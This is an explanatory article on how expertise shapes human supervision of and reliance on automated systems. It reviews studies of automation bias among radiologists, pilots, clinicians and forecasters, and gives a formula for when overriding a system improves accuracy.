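# How expertise affects human supervision of automated systems and willingness to delegate to them

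## What do expertise, supervision and delegation mean, and when is an override worth making?

In human supervision of automation, a person hands work to a machine, checks the result and can step in. Pilots supervise autopilots, radiologists supervise software that marks suspicious spots on scans, and programmers supervise AI systems that write code. Detailed knowledge of the work should help a person notice the machine's mistakes, but it may also lead that person to redo work that was already right, or to refuse to hand it over at all. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have run experiments on how expertise affects supervision and delegation. They often use the same words for different things, so the terms need defining before anyone can compare the findings.

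An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst, and radiologists look for aneurysms on magnetic resonance scans of the brain's blood vessels. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read twenty such scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial AI software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel. Three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience rated 19 of 30 of these harmless spots as certainly normal when they read alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the false marks. Three certified neuroradiologists rated 19 of 30 as certainly normal both times. The residents also gained the most from the software, which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. With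 three readers in each group the numbers are rough, but they show why the question of whether experts supervise better should treat rejecting the software's errors separately from benefiting from its help.

### Task expertise, tool experience and AI literacy

The residents lacked task expertise, which is knowledge and skill in the work itself, with or without a tool. Tool experience is practice with a particular automated system, regardless of how much someone knows about the task. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail. A person can have one of these without another. For example, a neuroradiologist with twenty years of experience may never have used the aneurysm software, and a computer science student may know how image classifiers go wrong but be unable to find the artery.

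Studies do not always separate domain expertise from experience with automated tools. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, notes that many of them only sort people into "domain experts" and "lay users", although AI literacy also affects how someone interprets a system's output. A mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, separately recorded how much and how recently each radiologist had classified mammograms and used detection software. A senior radiologist had suggested the second variable because many colleagues had bad memories of older detection programs and might distrust a new one. Experience with tools can make a person either more or less willing to rely on a system.

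Researchers usually measure task expertise by job title and years of service. Kim and colleagues used both. *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills) compared eleven physicians and pediatricians with ten medical students who had no pediatric specialization. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) used a task about insects and their relatives, and counted anyone with at least a year of university coursework in entomology as experienced. Participants also rated their own familiarity from 1 to 7. The two groups' ratings differed very clearly, although according to the paper, novices may overrate themselves and experts may underrate themselves. Machine learning research defines expertise even more loosely. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers on systems built with expert help. These papers often left "expert" undefined and rarely looked beyond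 formal education and professional certification.

These proxies can disagree because they measure different things. Years of service measure exposure, but people learn at different rates from the same exposure. A title certifies competence in a broad field, while the task in an experiment may involve only a small part of that field. Self-ratings depend on whom people compare themselves with. A test score comes closest to measuring the skill itself, but it covers only the cases on the test, and luck affects it.

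Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used several of these measures on the same people. Their 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI help, and 136 reported their years of experience, whether they specialized in the chest, and whether they had used AI tools before. None of the three reliably predicted who gained from the help. Skill measured directly, as each radiologist's error when working alone, did not predict the gain overall either, so the crudeness of the other measures may not explain the result.

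The same study shows that measuring radiologists' skill and their gain from AI on the same cases can mislead. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of unassisted cases will look unskilled, and will probably do better on those cases the next time, with or without software. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same cases for both measurements, they got a strong but entirely spurious result in which weaker radiologists gained more. It disappeared once they used separate cases. Any report that AI gives the least skilled people the largest gains needs this check.

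Most AI literacy scales measure how literate people think they are. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, of which 13 were self-report and 3 were based on performance. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers a questionnaire that used both methods. One part asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." The other part consisted of multiple-choice problems, including one that asked for which classroom task a chatbot should have a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied. Scores on the two parts correlated only weakly, and some teachers clearly overestimated themselves while others underestimated themselves.

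Other samples gave similar results. Among 514 adults, the test introduced in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) correlated at .58 with another knowledge test but at .04 with self-rated literacy. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled the second correlation with two others and obtained .055, with a 95% interval from −.047 to .156. All three studies came from one research program, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it does not support using self-ratings in place of test scores. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the conceptual point that a self-report scale measures what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself.

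Composite measures also make it hard to tell which aspect of expertise produced an effect. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of decisions in national security settings, scored AI knowledge with two quiz questions and AI experience with questions about programming and the use of applications. It also combined knowledge, experience and familiarity into one index. Even a good knowledge test doesn't show how someone will behave, since, as Verí points out, someone well informed about AI can still rely on it in the wrong cases.

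### Advice and delegation, trust and reliance

Most laboratory work on the subject is about advice. It follows psychologists' judge-advisor framework, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to research on advice between humans. A "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Usually the judge answers alone, sees the recommendation and then answers again. Researchers measure how often people switch to the advisor's answer (the switch fraction) or, for numerical estimates, how far they move towards it (the weight of advice). If someone guesses 100, is advised 140 and settles on 110, they have moved a quarter of the way, so the weight of advice is 0.25.

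Delegation means letting a system decide or act in one's place. A delegated decision stands until someone stops it, unlike a recommendation, which someone has to adopt first. The supervisor must therefore decide whether to hand over the work, often before seeing any output, and then how closely to check it.

People's stated willingness to delegate is a poor guide to how much they delegate. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour to work on a data analysis assignment with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with few instructions. A survey beforehand covered their skill, trust in AI and comfort with delegating, and logs and recordings showed how much they handed over. Stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved people stayed in the work.

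Trust is also distinct from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is the behavior of accepting a system's output or acting on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that trust scores do not reveal whether people rely on a system in the right cases. People may have to use a system they distrust, or they may trust a system fully but still do the work themselves because they take pride in it. Ma and colleagues found that participants with more trust in the agent were more satisfied and felt less mental strain, but raters did not judge their work to be better.

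The review also reports that the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers. So there is plenty of research on reliance, but much less of it is about people who know the task well.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

A supervisor can accept or reject an output that is either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. An experiment on used-car prices illustrates them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 adults who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally, whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. An AI system gave its verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right exactly 75% of the time. The percentages below come from the 60 participants who saw only the overall verdict.

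| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance: 50.8% of decisions | Under-reliance: 24.2% |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance: 14.1% | Correction: 10.9% |

An override, shown in the right-hand column, replaces the system's output with a person's own decision. Across all conditions of this experiment, overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they removed them.

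The table can count an error as over-reliance even when the software did not cause it, as when a radiologist has already mistaken a vessel loop for an aneurysm before the software marks the same spot. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter count, which starts from the person's first answer. Over-reliance means changing a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer after receiving right advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used this count in a quiz experiment and found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, while AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The two percentages have different denominators, so calculating the number of errors of each kind also requires knowing how often each situation arose.

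Over-reliance and under-reliance are outcomes, and other terms describe the tendencies that may cause them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The residents who took falsely marked loops for possible aneurysms made commission errors. Missing a real aneurysm because the software had not marked it would be an omission error. Kim and colleagues report that many of the readers in their study worried little about such misses because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss almost nothing.

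Complacency means too little monitoring of automation that usually works. A complacent supervisor can go a long time without making a mistake, because poor monitoring leads to mistakes only when the system fails. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, identifies both automation bias and algorithm aversion as problems that can worsen the combined performance of reader and software.

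A single decision is not enough to identify any of these tendencies. A resident may carefully study a loop that the software has marked, be unable to tell it from an aneurysm, and accept the software's answer. This counts as over-reliance in the table, but the cause is a lack of knowledge, which a warning to trust the software less would not fix.

### When an override pays

Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. The supervisor corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right outputs. Of all cases, *a*(1 − *f*) were right and stay right, and (1 − *a*)*c* were wrong and become right. Together they give the accuracy of person and machine:

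joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Accepting everything would yield *a*. Supervision therefore improves on the machine alone only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, or equivalently *c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side of the second version is the odds that the system is right. If the system is right 90% of the time, a supervisor must be more than 9 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the supervisor must be more than 99 times as likely.

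The table compares three invented supervisors to show how much *f* matters. The last column gives *c*/(*c* + *f*), the system accuracy above which each supervisor does more harm than good.

| Invented supervisor | *c* | *f* | Fixed and spoiled per 1,000 cases at *a* = 0.90 | Joint accuracy at *a* = 0.90 | Joint accuracy at *a* = 0.99 | Harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 0.60 | 0.05 | 60 and 45 | 91.5% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
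| Novice | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 and 9 | 90.1% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Controlling expert | 0.60 | 0.15 | 60 and 135 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 80.0% |

The two experts catch the same errors, but the controlling one lowers accuracy from 90% to 82.5%, only because they replace right outputs. The careful expert has a small advantage over the novice, catching six times as many errors but producing only 14 more right answers in a thousand. Once the system reaches 99%, the careful expert lowers accuracy to about 94.7%, and the novice does better by interfering less. To improve on a system that accurate, someone who catches 60% of errors would have to spoil fewer than about 6 right outputs in every 1,000.

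The invented expert behaves the same way whatever the system's accuracy, but real experts probably don't. A person who learns that a system seldom errs may override it less, which lowers *f* but is likely to lower *c* too. It therefore helps to distinguish how often people follow a system from how well they choose when to follow it, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does formally. The same overall rate of following can produce very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two thirds of cases. Their joint accuracy is 100% if every override corrects an error, but 33.3% if every override rejects a right answer.

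Real supervisors can fall well short of the threshold. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw only the overall verdict overrode 32.2% of right advice (*f* = 0.322) and 43.8% of wrong advice (*c* = 0.438). The ratio of *c* to *f* was about 1.4 where 3 was needed, and joint accuracy was 61.8%, against 75% for the AI alone. Another group saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations for each. That group caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4%) but reached 66.9% accuracy because it also overrode less right advice. Mishra and colleagues interpret this as participants becoming more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. The participants received no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn from results how reliable the AI was.

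A single override is hard to judge by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes judging reliance by outcome (whether the system's output was right) from judging it by strategy (whether the system was more likely to be right than the person). A supervisor who overrules a system with a much better record and happens to be right has done well by the first standard and badly by the second. Supervisors can apply only the second standard when deciding whether to override, and to do so they need some idea of their own accuracy as well as the system's.

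### Costs, time and accountability

The formula gives every error the same weight, but Kim and colleagues' readers agreed that missing an aneurysm is far worse than a false alarm, though false alarms can also lead to invasive examinations with complications of their own. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a missed aneurysm does 20 times as much harm as a needless follow-up scan, and that the careful expert reviews 1,000 marks, of which 900 are right. If a needless scan counts as one unit of harm, dismissing 60 false marks prevents 60 units and dismissing 45 real aneurysms causes 900, so patients are worse off even though accuracy has risen. On unmarked scans, the same weighting favours overriding, because an override there can add an aneurysm the software missed, at the risk of a needless scan.

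The accuracy *a* can also differ sharply between kinds of output. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of these aneurysms at about 2%. If software were right for 95% of people with an aneurysm and 95% of those without one, then among 1,000 people it would correctly mark 19 of the 20 who have an aneurysm and wrongly mark 49 of the 980 who do not. It would be right about only 28% of the scans it marked, but 99.9% of those it left unmarked. A radiologist who treated both kinds of output as "95% accurate" would dismiss too few marks and second-guess too many unmarked scans.

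Joint accuracy also leaves out the time that software saves and the time that checking takes. In the aneurysm study, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan with the software. At 136 seconds a case, the hypothetical careful expert would spend about 38 hours checking 1,000 cases to gain 15 correct answers. The formula also treats *c* as constant over those hours, although a supervisor's attention may fade.

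An override can be justified by every consideration above and still be the riskier choice for the person who signs the report, because that person answers for the result. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for fear of legal consequences, even when they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring physicians become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with the software has to justify the disagreement.

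## Are experts less likely to follow a wrong recommendation?

Researchers usually test how people handle wrong advice by mixing faulty recommendations in with good ones and counting how often participants follow them. Most of the experiments that compare levels of task expertise find that beginners follow wrong advice more often than experienced people do. But experienced people still follow a great deal of it, and part of their advantage comes from being more accurate before they see any advice.

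### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. Their main job was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into the red. Half the students had a computerized aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but said that all the other instruments were always accurate.

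Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them, and for six others it recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students who flew without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

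These students underrated the aid, so excessive trust is a poor explanation. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed its wrong instructions even though the correct answer was on the same screen. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) nevertheless treated the experiment, which Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, as a warning about cockpit design.

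Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put professional pilots rather than undergraduates through simulated flights with similar traps. The pilots all flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. They made both omission and commission errors. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable regardless were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. This is worrying because a supervisor who wrongly remembers checking has no reason to check again.

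The students and the pilots did different tasks, so comparing their error rates would not show how much flying experience helps. The pilots' results do show that people with professional training can still follow a wrong recommendation.

### Mammograms with planted errors

A direct comparison requires people of different experience to work on the same cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which appeared to come from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

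| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, but the very experienced readers did better when the suggestions were wrong. Of the 12 wrongly labeled mammograms, radiologists with five months of practice classified two or three correctly on average, and those with eleven years classified five or six correctly. The moderately experienced group, with eight months more practice than the inexperienced group, got only about three right. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions could miss the difference between inexperienced and very experienced readers.

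Inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow suggestions that made a finding look more suspicious than it was. On the researchers' measure of bias, they averaged 4.0 in these cases, against 2.4 and 1.2 for the other two groups. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, their median rating was 9 out of 10 for the AI's accuracy and 2 out of 10 for their own skill. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to affect readers, particularly the less experienced ones. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), he said he was surprised that highly experienced radiologists were affected too.

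Nobody read these mammograms without the AI, so the last column of the table does not measure how much the AI's wrong advice influenced each group. Some of the 12 may have been hard, and inexperienced readers might have got many of them wrong on their own. A reader could also reject the AI's category and then pick another wrong one. The experiment therefore does not show whether the very experienced readers were better at resisting the advice or simply better at reading those images.

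### Clinicians who answered before they saw the advice

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students to judge from 21 photographs whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or showed an acute infection. Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with made-up AI probabilities that pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 images and the wrong one for three.

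Hedman and colleagues express automation bias as a ratio, counting only the occasions when a participant was right at first and then saw wrong advice. Across the whole sample, participants changed to a wrong answer on 174 of these occasions and kept the right one on 148, a ratio of about 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean they lost half of their right answers, so the published ratios can be converted to approximate percentages. The fourth column comes from a similar ratio in the paper for wrong first answers followed by right advice.

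| Clinical experience | Bias ratio | Right answers lost after wrong advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Accuracy on the three wrongly labeled images, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 48% | 35%, then 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 50% | 40%, then 24% |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 57% | 42%, then 27% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 60% | 56%, then 36% |

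The ratio falls steadily with experience, but wrong advice misled even the most experienced physicians. Their ratio of 0.9 means they gave up nearly half of their right answers, and on the three wrongly labeled images their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students' did. These figures contradict Hedman and colleagues' own statement that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". The physicians finished 19 points ahead of the students, but they had started 21 points ahead, so most of their advantage under wrong advice was diagnostic skill they already had.

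Experience did seem to help people tell right advice from wrong. The most experienced physicians responded more to right advice, while students responded more to wrong advice. However, the three wrongly labeled images were harder than the rest. Without help, participants got only 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others. The difference between responses to right and wrong advice therefore partly reflects how difficult the images were.

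Radiographers, who take X-ray images and in some cases report on them, showed a similar pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three examinations of the arm or hand from a set of 21. They gave an answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced a real AI model, and then the model's verdict with a confidence percentage. Only 12 of the model's 21 verdicts were right, and one of the wrong ones had a confidence of 99.3%.

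Students said the AI's verdict had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, both groups improved by about the same amount (13.0 and 14.7 points), so the radiographers still benefited from good advice despite reporting fewer changes of mind. The groups differed significantly in how often they reported changing their minds, but not in accuracy, so the radiographers' smaller drop could be due to chance.

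*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference between trainees and experts, but it is also the smallest experiment. In it, 21 clinicians each read four real case histories and said whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software highlighted relevant behavior in the text and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training made the right decision 0% of the time, compared with 67% for fully trained clinicians.

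Those percentages rest on four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Four of the six concerned a child called River in the study, whose file still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying that the child had autism. Two of the four trained clinicians who saw River's file with the software got it right. Among those who saw it without the software, three of four trainees were right and neither of the two trained clinicians was. One or two people's reading of that sentence could change the result, so it is weak evidence that training protects against following wrong recommendations. When the software was right, trained clinicians did somewhat worse than trainees, at 56% against 69%.

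*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of AI would still follow its wrong recommendations. The 44 participants, all licensed physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included practice in evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

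Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the second group's six recommendations were flawed, so if those cases accounted for the whole difference, scores on them fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI and did not compare junior with senior doctors. But it does show that a medical degree and a course on AI are not enough to make people catch planted errors, even when they are free to ignore the advice.

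### How knowledge protects, and where it stops

Experts can form an opinion without the machine, and disagreeing with a wrong recommendation gives them a reason to look again. Beginners who have no firm opinion may not notice the error. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes experiments in which physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it. But physicians also deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before making up their minds, especially if a language model's explanation came with it.

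Dermatologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's were much harder to mislead. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant. They then saw an AI rating, which was wrong for five of the lesions, and could revise their own. They kept a correct answer despite wrong advice 85.6% of the time, compared with 46% in the eardrum experiment.

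Several things besides commitment could explain that difference. The dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, while the Swedish participants knew nothing about theirs. Küper and colleagues picked the wrongly labeled lesions at random, so these were not especially hard. Also, any slider rating above 60 counted as correct for a malignant lesion, so a dermatologist who moved from 90 to 65 under the AI's influence would still count as having kept the right answer.

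Years of practice made very little difference among these dermatologists. More experienced ones trusted the AI less and so kept their right answers slightly more often, but only by about one percentage point per decade of experience. One possible reason is that experience had not made them better at the task itself. Without help, dermatologists with up to five years of experience were right 63.5% of the time and the rest 64.1%, so the more experienced group had no obvious advantage in judging the AI's advice.

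Expertise can also protect people by helping them recognize where a machine is likely to go wrong. In the aneurysm study, false marks swayed the residents but not the certified neuroradiologists, perhaps because the neuroradiologists had seen many vessel loops that looked like aneurysms. This knowledge helps most against commission errors, because a false mark shows the expert where to check.

When an AI misses something, the expert gets no such clue. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, reports an eye-tracking experiment in which readers found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. In those cases they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. A radiologist who knows what a tumor looks like may still miss one in an area they only glanced at.

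Even a supervisor who looks carefully may have good reason to accept the system's recommendation. The eardrum experiment included 1,852 occasions on which either the participant's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The AI was right on 1,530 of them (83%). A participant who disagreed with it and had no further evidence would have done well to switch every time. Hedman and colleagues' ratio counts such a switch as automation bias whenever the AI is wrong. To reject only the wrong advice, a physician needs to recognize when the AI is wrong, and on those images even the most experienced physicians were right just 56% of the time without help.

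### How much the numbers can bear

Comparisons of how experts and novices respond to wrong advice are based on few decisions. The third column below shows how many decisions each study's most experienced group made after seeing wrong advice.

| Study | Share of cases with wrong advice | Decisions by the most experienced group after wrong advice | Comparison without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | 60 | None |
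| Hedman and colleagues | 3 of 21 | 102 | Same people, same images |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 | 39 | Same people, same images |
| Leroy and colleagues | 2 of 8 | 6 | Other clinicians, same cases |

The 60 decisions in the mammography experiment come from only five people, so one unusually stubborn radiologist could noticeably shift the result. The 102 decisions in the eardrum experiment concern only three images, so one confusing photograph could do the same. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, covers the mammography experiment, the trial of AI-trained physicians, and other research on harm. Sánchez concludes that the evidence comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

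Researchers make errors common so that each participant sees enough of them to measure their effect, but this can distort behavior in either direction. Frequent errors may put people on their guard. In the radiography experiment, trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups after only three examinations. Software that errs less often would mislead people less often, but they might be less prepared for each error. The rates in these experiments are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many patients are harmed by wrong advice in practice.

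The settings were also artificial. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and many of the radiographers looked at the X-rays on their phones. Planted errors may not resemble real ones either. Experts will have less of an advantage than they do against randomly placed errors if a real system tends to fail on images that humans also find hard, and more if it makes blunders that no trained person would make.

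None of these studies randomly assigned experience, so its effects are mixed with those of age, rank and confidence. Hedman and colleagues point out that their participants' years of clinical work may not reflect their experience with ears, and 11 of the 34 people in the most experienced group were still training as general practitioners. The most experienced group was also the most confident, with and without the AI.

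A confident senior doctor who dislikes software would seem well protected against wrong advice, but would reject right advice too. That doesn't describe the most experienced physicians in the eardrum experiment, who accepted more right advice than the students did. It might describe the trained clinicians in the autism experiment, but 16 decisions with right advice are too few to be sure.

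## Do experts reject advice they should take?

People who know a task well have more grounds for rejecting advice, whether it is right or wrong. Doctors often leave accurate decision aids unused. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes an emergency room where physicians had to use a formula for predicting acute heart disease while researchers tested it. The formula was highly accurate, but physicians applied it to only 2.8% of patients once it became optional. In a survey of US emergency physicians, 96% knew of a simple and effective rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

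These figures cover only physicians, so they can't show whether beginners would have used the aids more. To find out, researchers need to give the same advice to people with different levels of knowledge and measure how much of it they take.

### How far people move towards advice

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

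In one task in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds". The true weight was 164. Suppose someone first guesses 183 and then changes to 177. They have moved 6 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 30%, and are still 13 pounds off. If they had moved halfway, to 173, they would have been 9 pounds off.

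According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move their estimates 30–35% of the way toward an advisor's, although moving 50% would usually be best when the advisor is a randomly chosen person. Averaging the estimates of two equally good judges cancels out some of their errors if they err independently.

The best weight to put on advice changes when one judge is more accurate than the other. If neither judge tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are independent, the best weight is *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²), where *s* is the typical size of the person's own errors and *a* is the typical size of the advisor's. Someone whose errors are twice as large as the advisor's should move 80% of the way toward the advice, and someone whose errors are half as large should move only 20%. An expert who barely moves may therefore be weighting the advice correctly, and researchers can tell only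 by measuring the accuracy of the final answers.

### Baseball fans and national security professionals

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, tested whether knowledge makes people less willing to use a good decision rule. As Sieck and Arkes recount, participants took a quiz on the rules of baseball and then guessed which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team standing. The researchers also told them that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75% of the time.

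Participants who did badly on the quiz relied more on this rule and picked significantly more winners than those who did well. But the knowledgeable participants were more confident in their picks. They should have departed from the rule only in years when their own choice was more likely to be right, but they evidently did so too often.

However, the quiz tested knowledge of baseball's rules, which reveal little about how award voters choose a winner. The high scorers may have overestimated their task expertise by mistaking knowledge of baseball for knowledge of the award. The researchers also did not assign knowledge or confidence at random, so the experiment does not prove that either one caused participants to neglect the rule.

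Logg and colleagues studied people who were closer to being experts in the task itself. In one experiment, 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public recruited online guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probabilities of three events. Everyone then received the same advice on each question and could revise their answers. Half the participants were led to believe that the advice came from an algorithm, and the other half that it came from people.

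Members of the public gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labeled as coming from a person. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 30% usual in such research. The public's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice had the "algorithm" label, and about as accurate when it had the "human" label. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the algorithm.

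The evidence that the experts discounted the advice is stronger than the evidence that discounting it made them less accurate. The table shows the advice's own error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, where a forecast of 50% always scores 0.50.

| Event | Advised probability | Did it happen? | Error of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
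| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
| The UK formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

Someone who copied all three forecasts would have had an average error of 0.68, worse than answering 50% every time. The advice on sanctions was badly wrong because of an event two days before the deadline, so ignoring it improved accuracy. Three forecasts are too few to establish how much the professionals would have gained from taking more advice.

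The two groups differed in gender and age as well as expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, and the professionals were seven years older on average. Two of the four questions had little to do with national security, and the main analysis of advice-taking pooled all four. The professionals' reluctance may therefore have come partly from a general habit of trusting their own judgment. Logg and colleagues do mention a similar result in law, where experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice about verdicts than law students did.

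### When the expert knows something the system doesn't

Experts can defend overruling a system on the grounds that they have information it lacks. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, illustrate this with an example based on the psychologist Paul Meehl's work. A formula uses the day of the week and the films showing to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema, but it doesn't take into account that the professor has just broken a leg. Someone who knows about the broken leg should overrule the formula.

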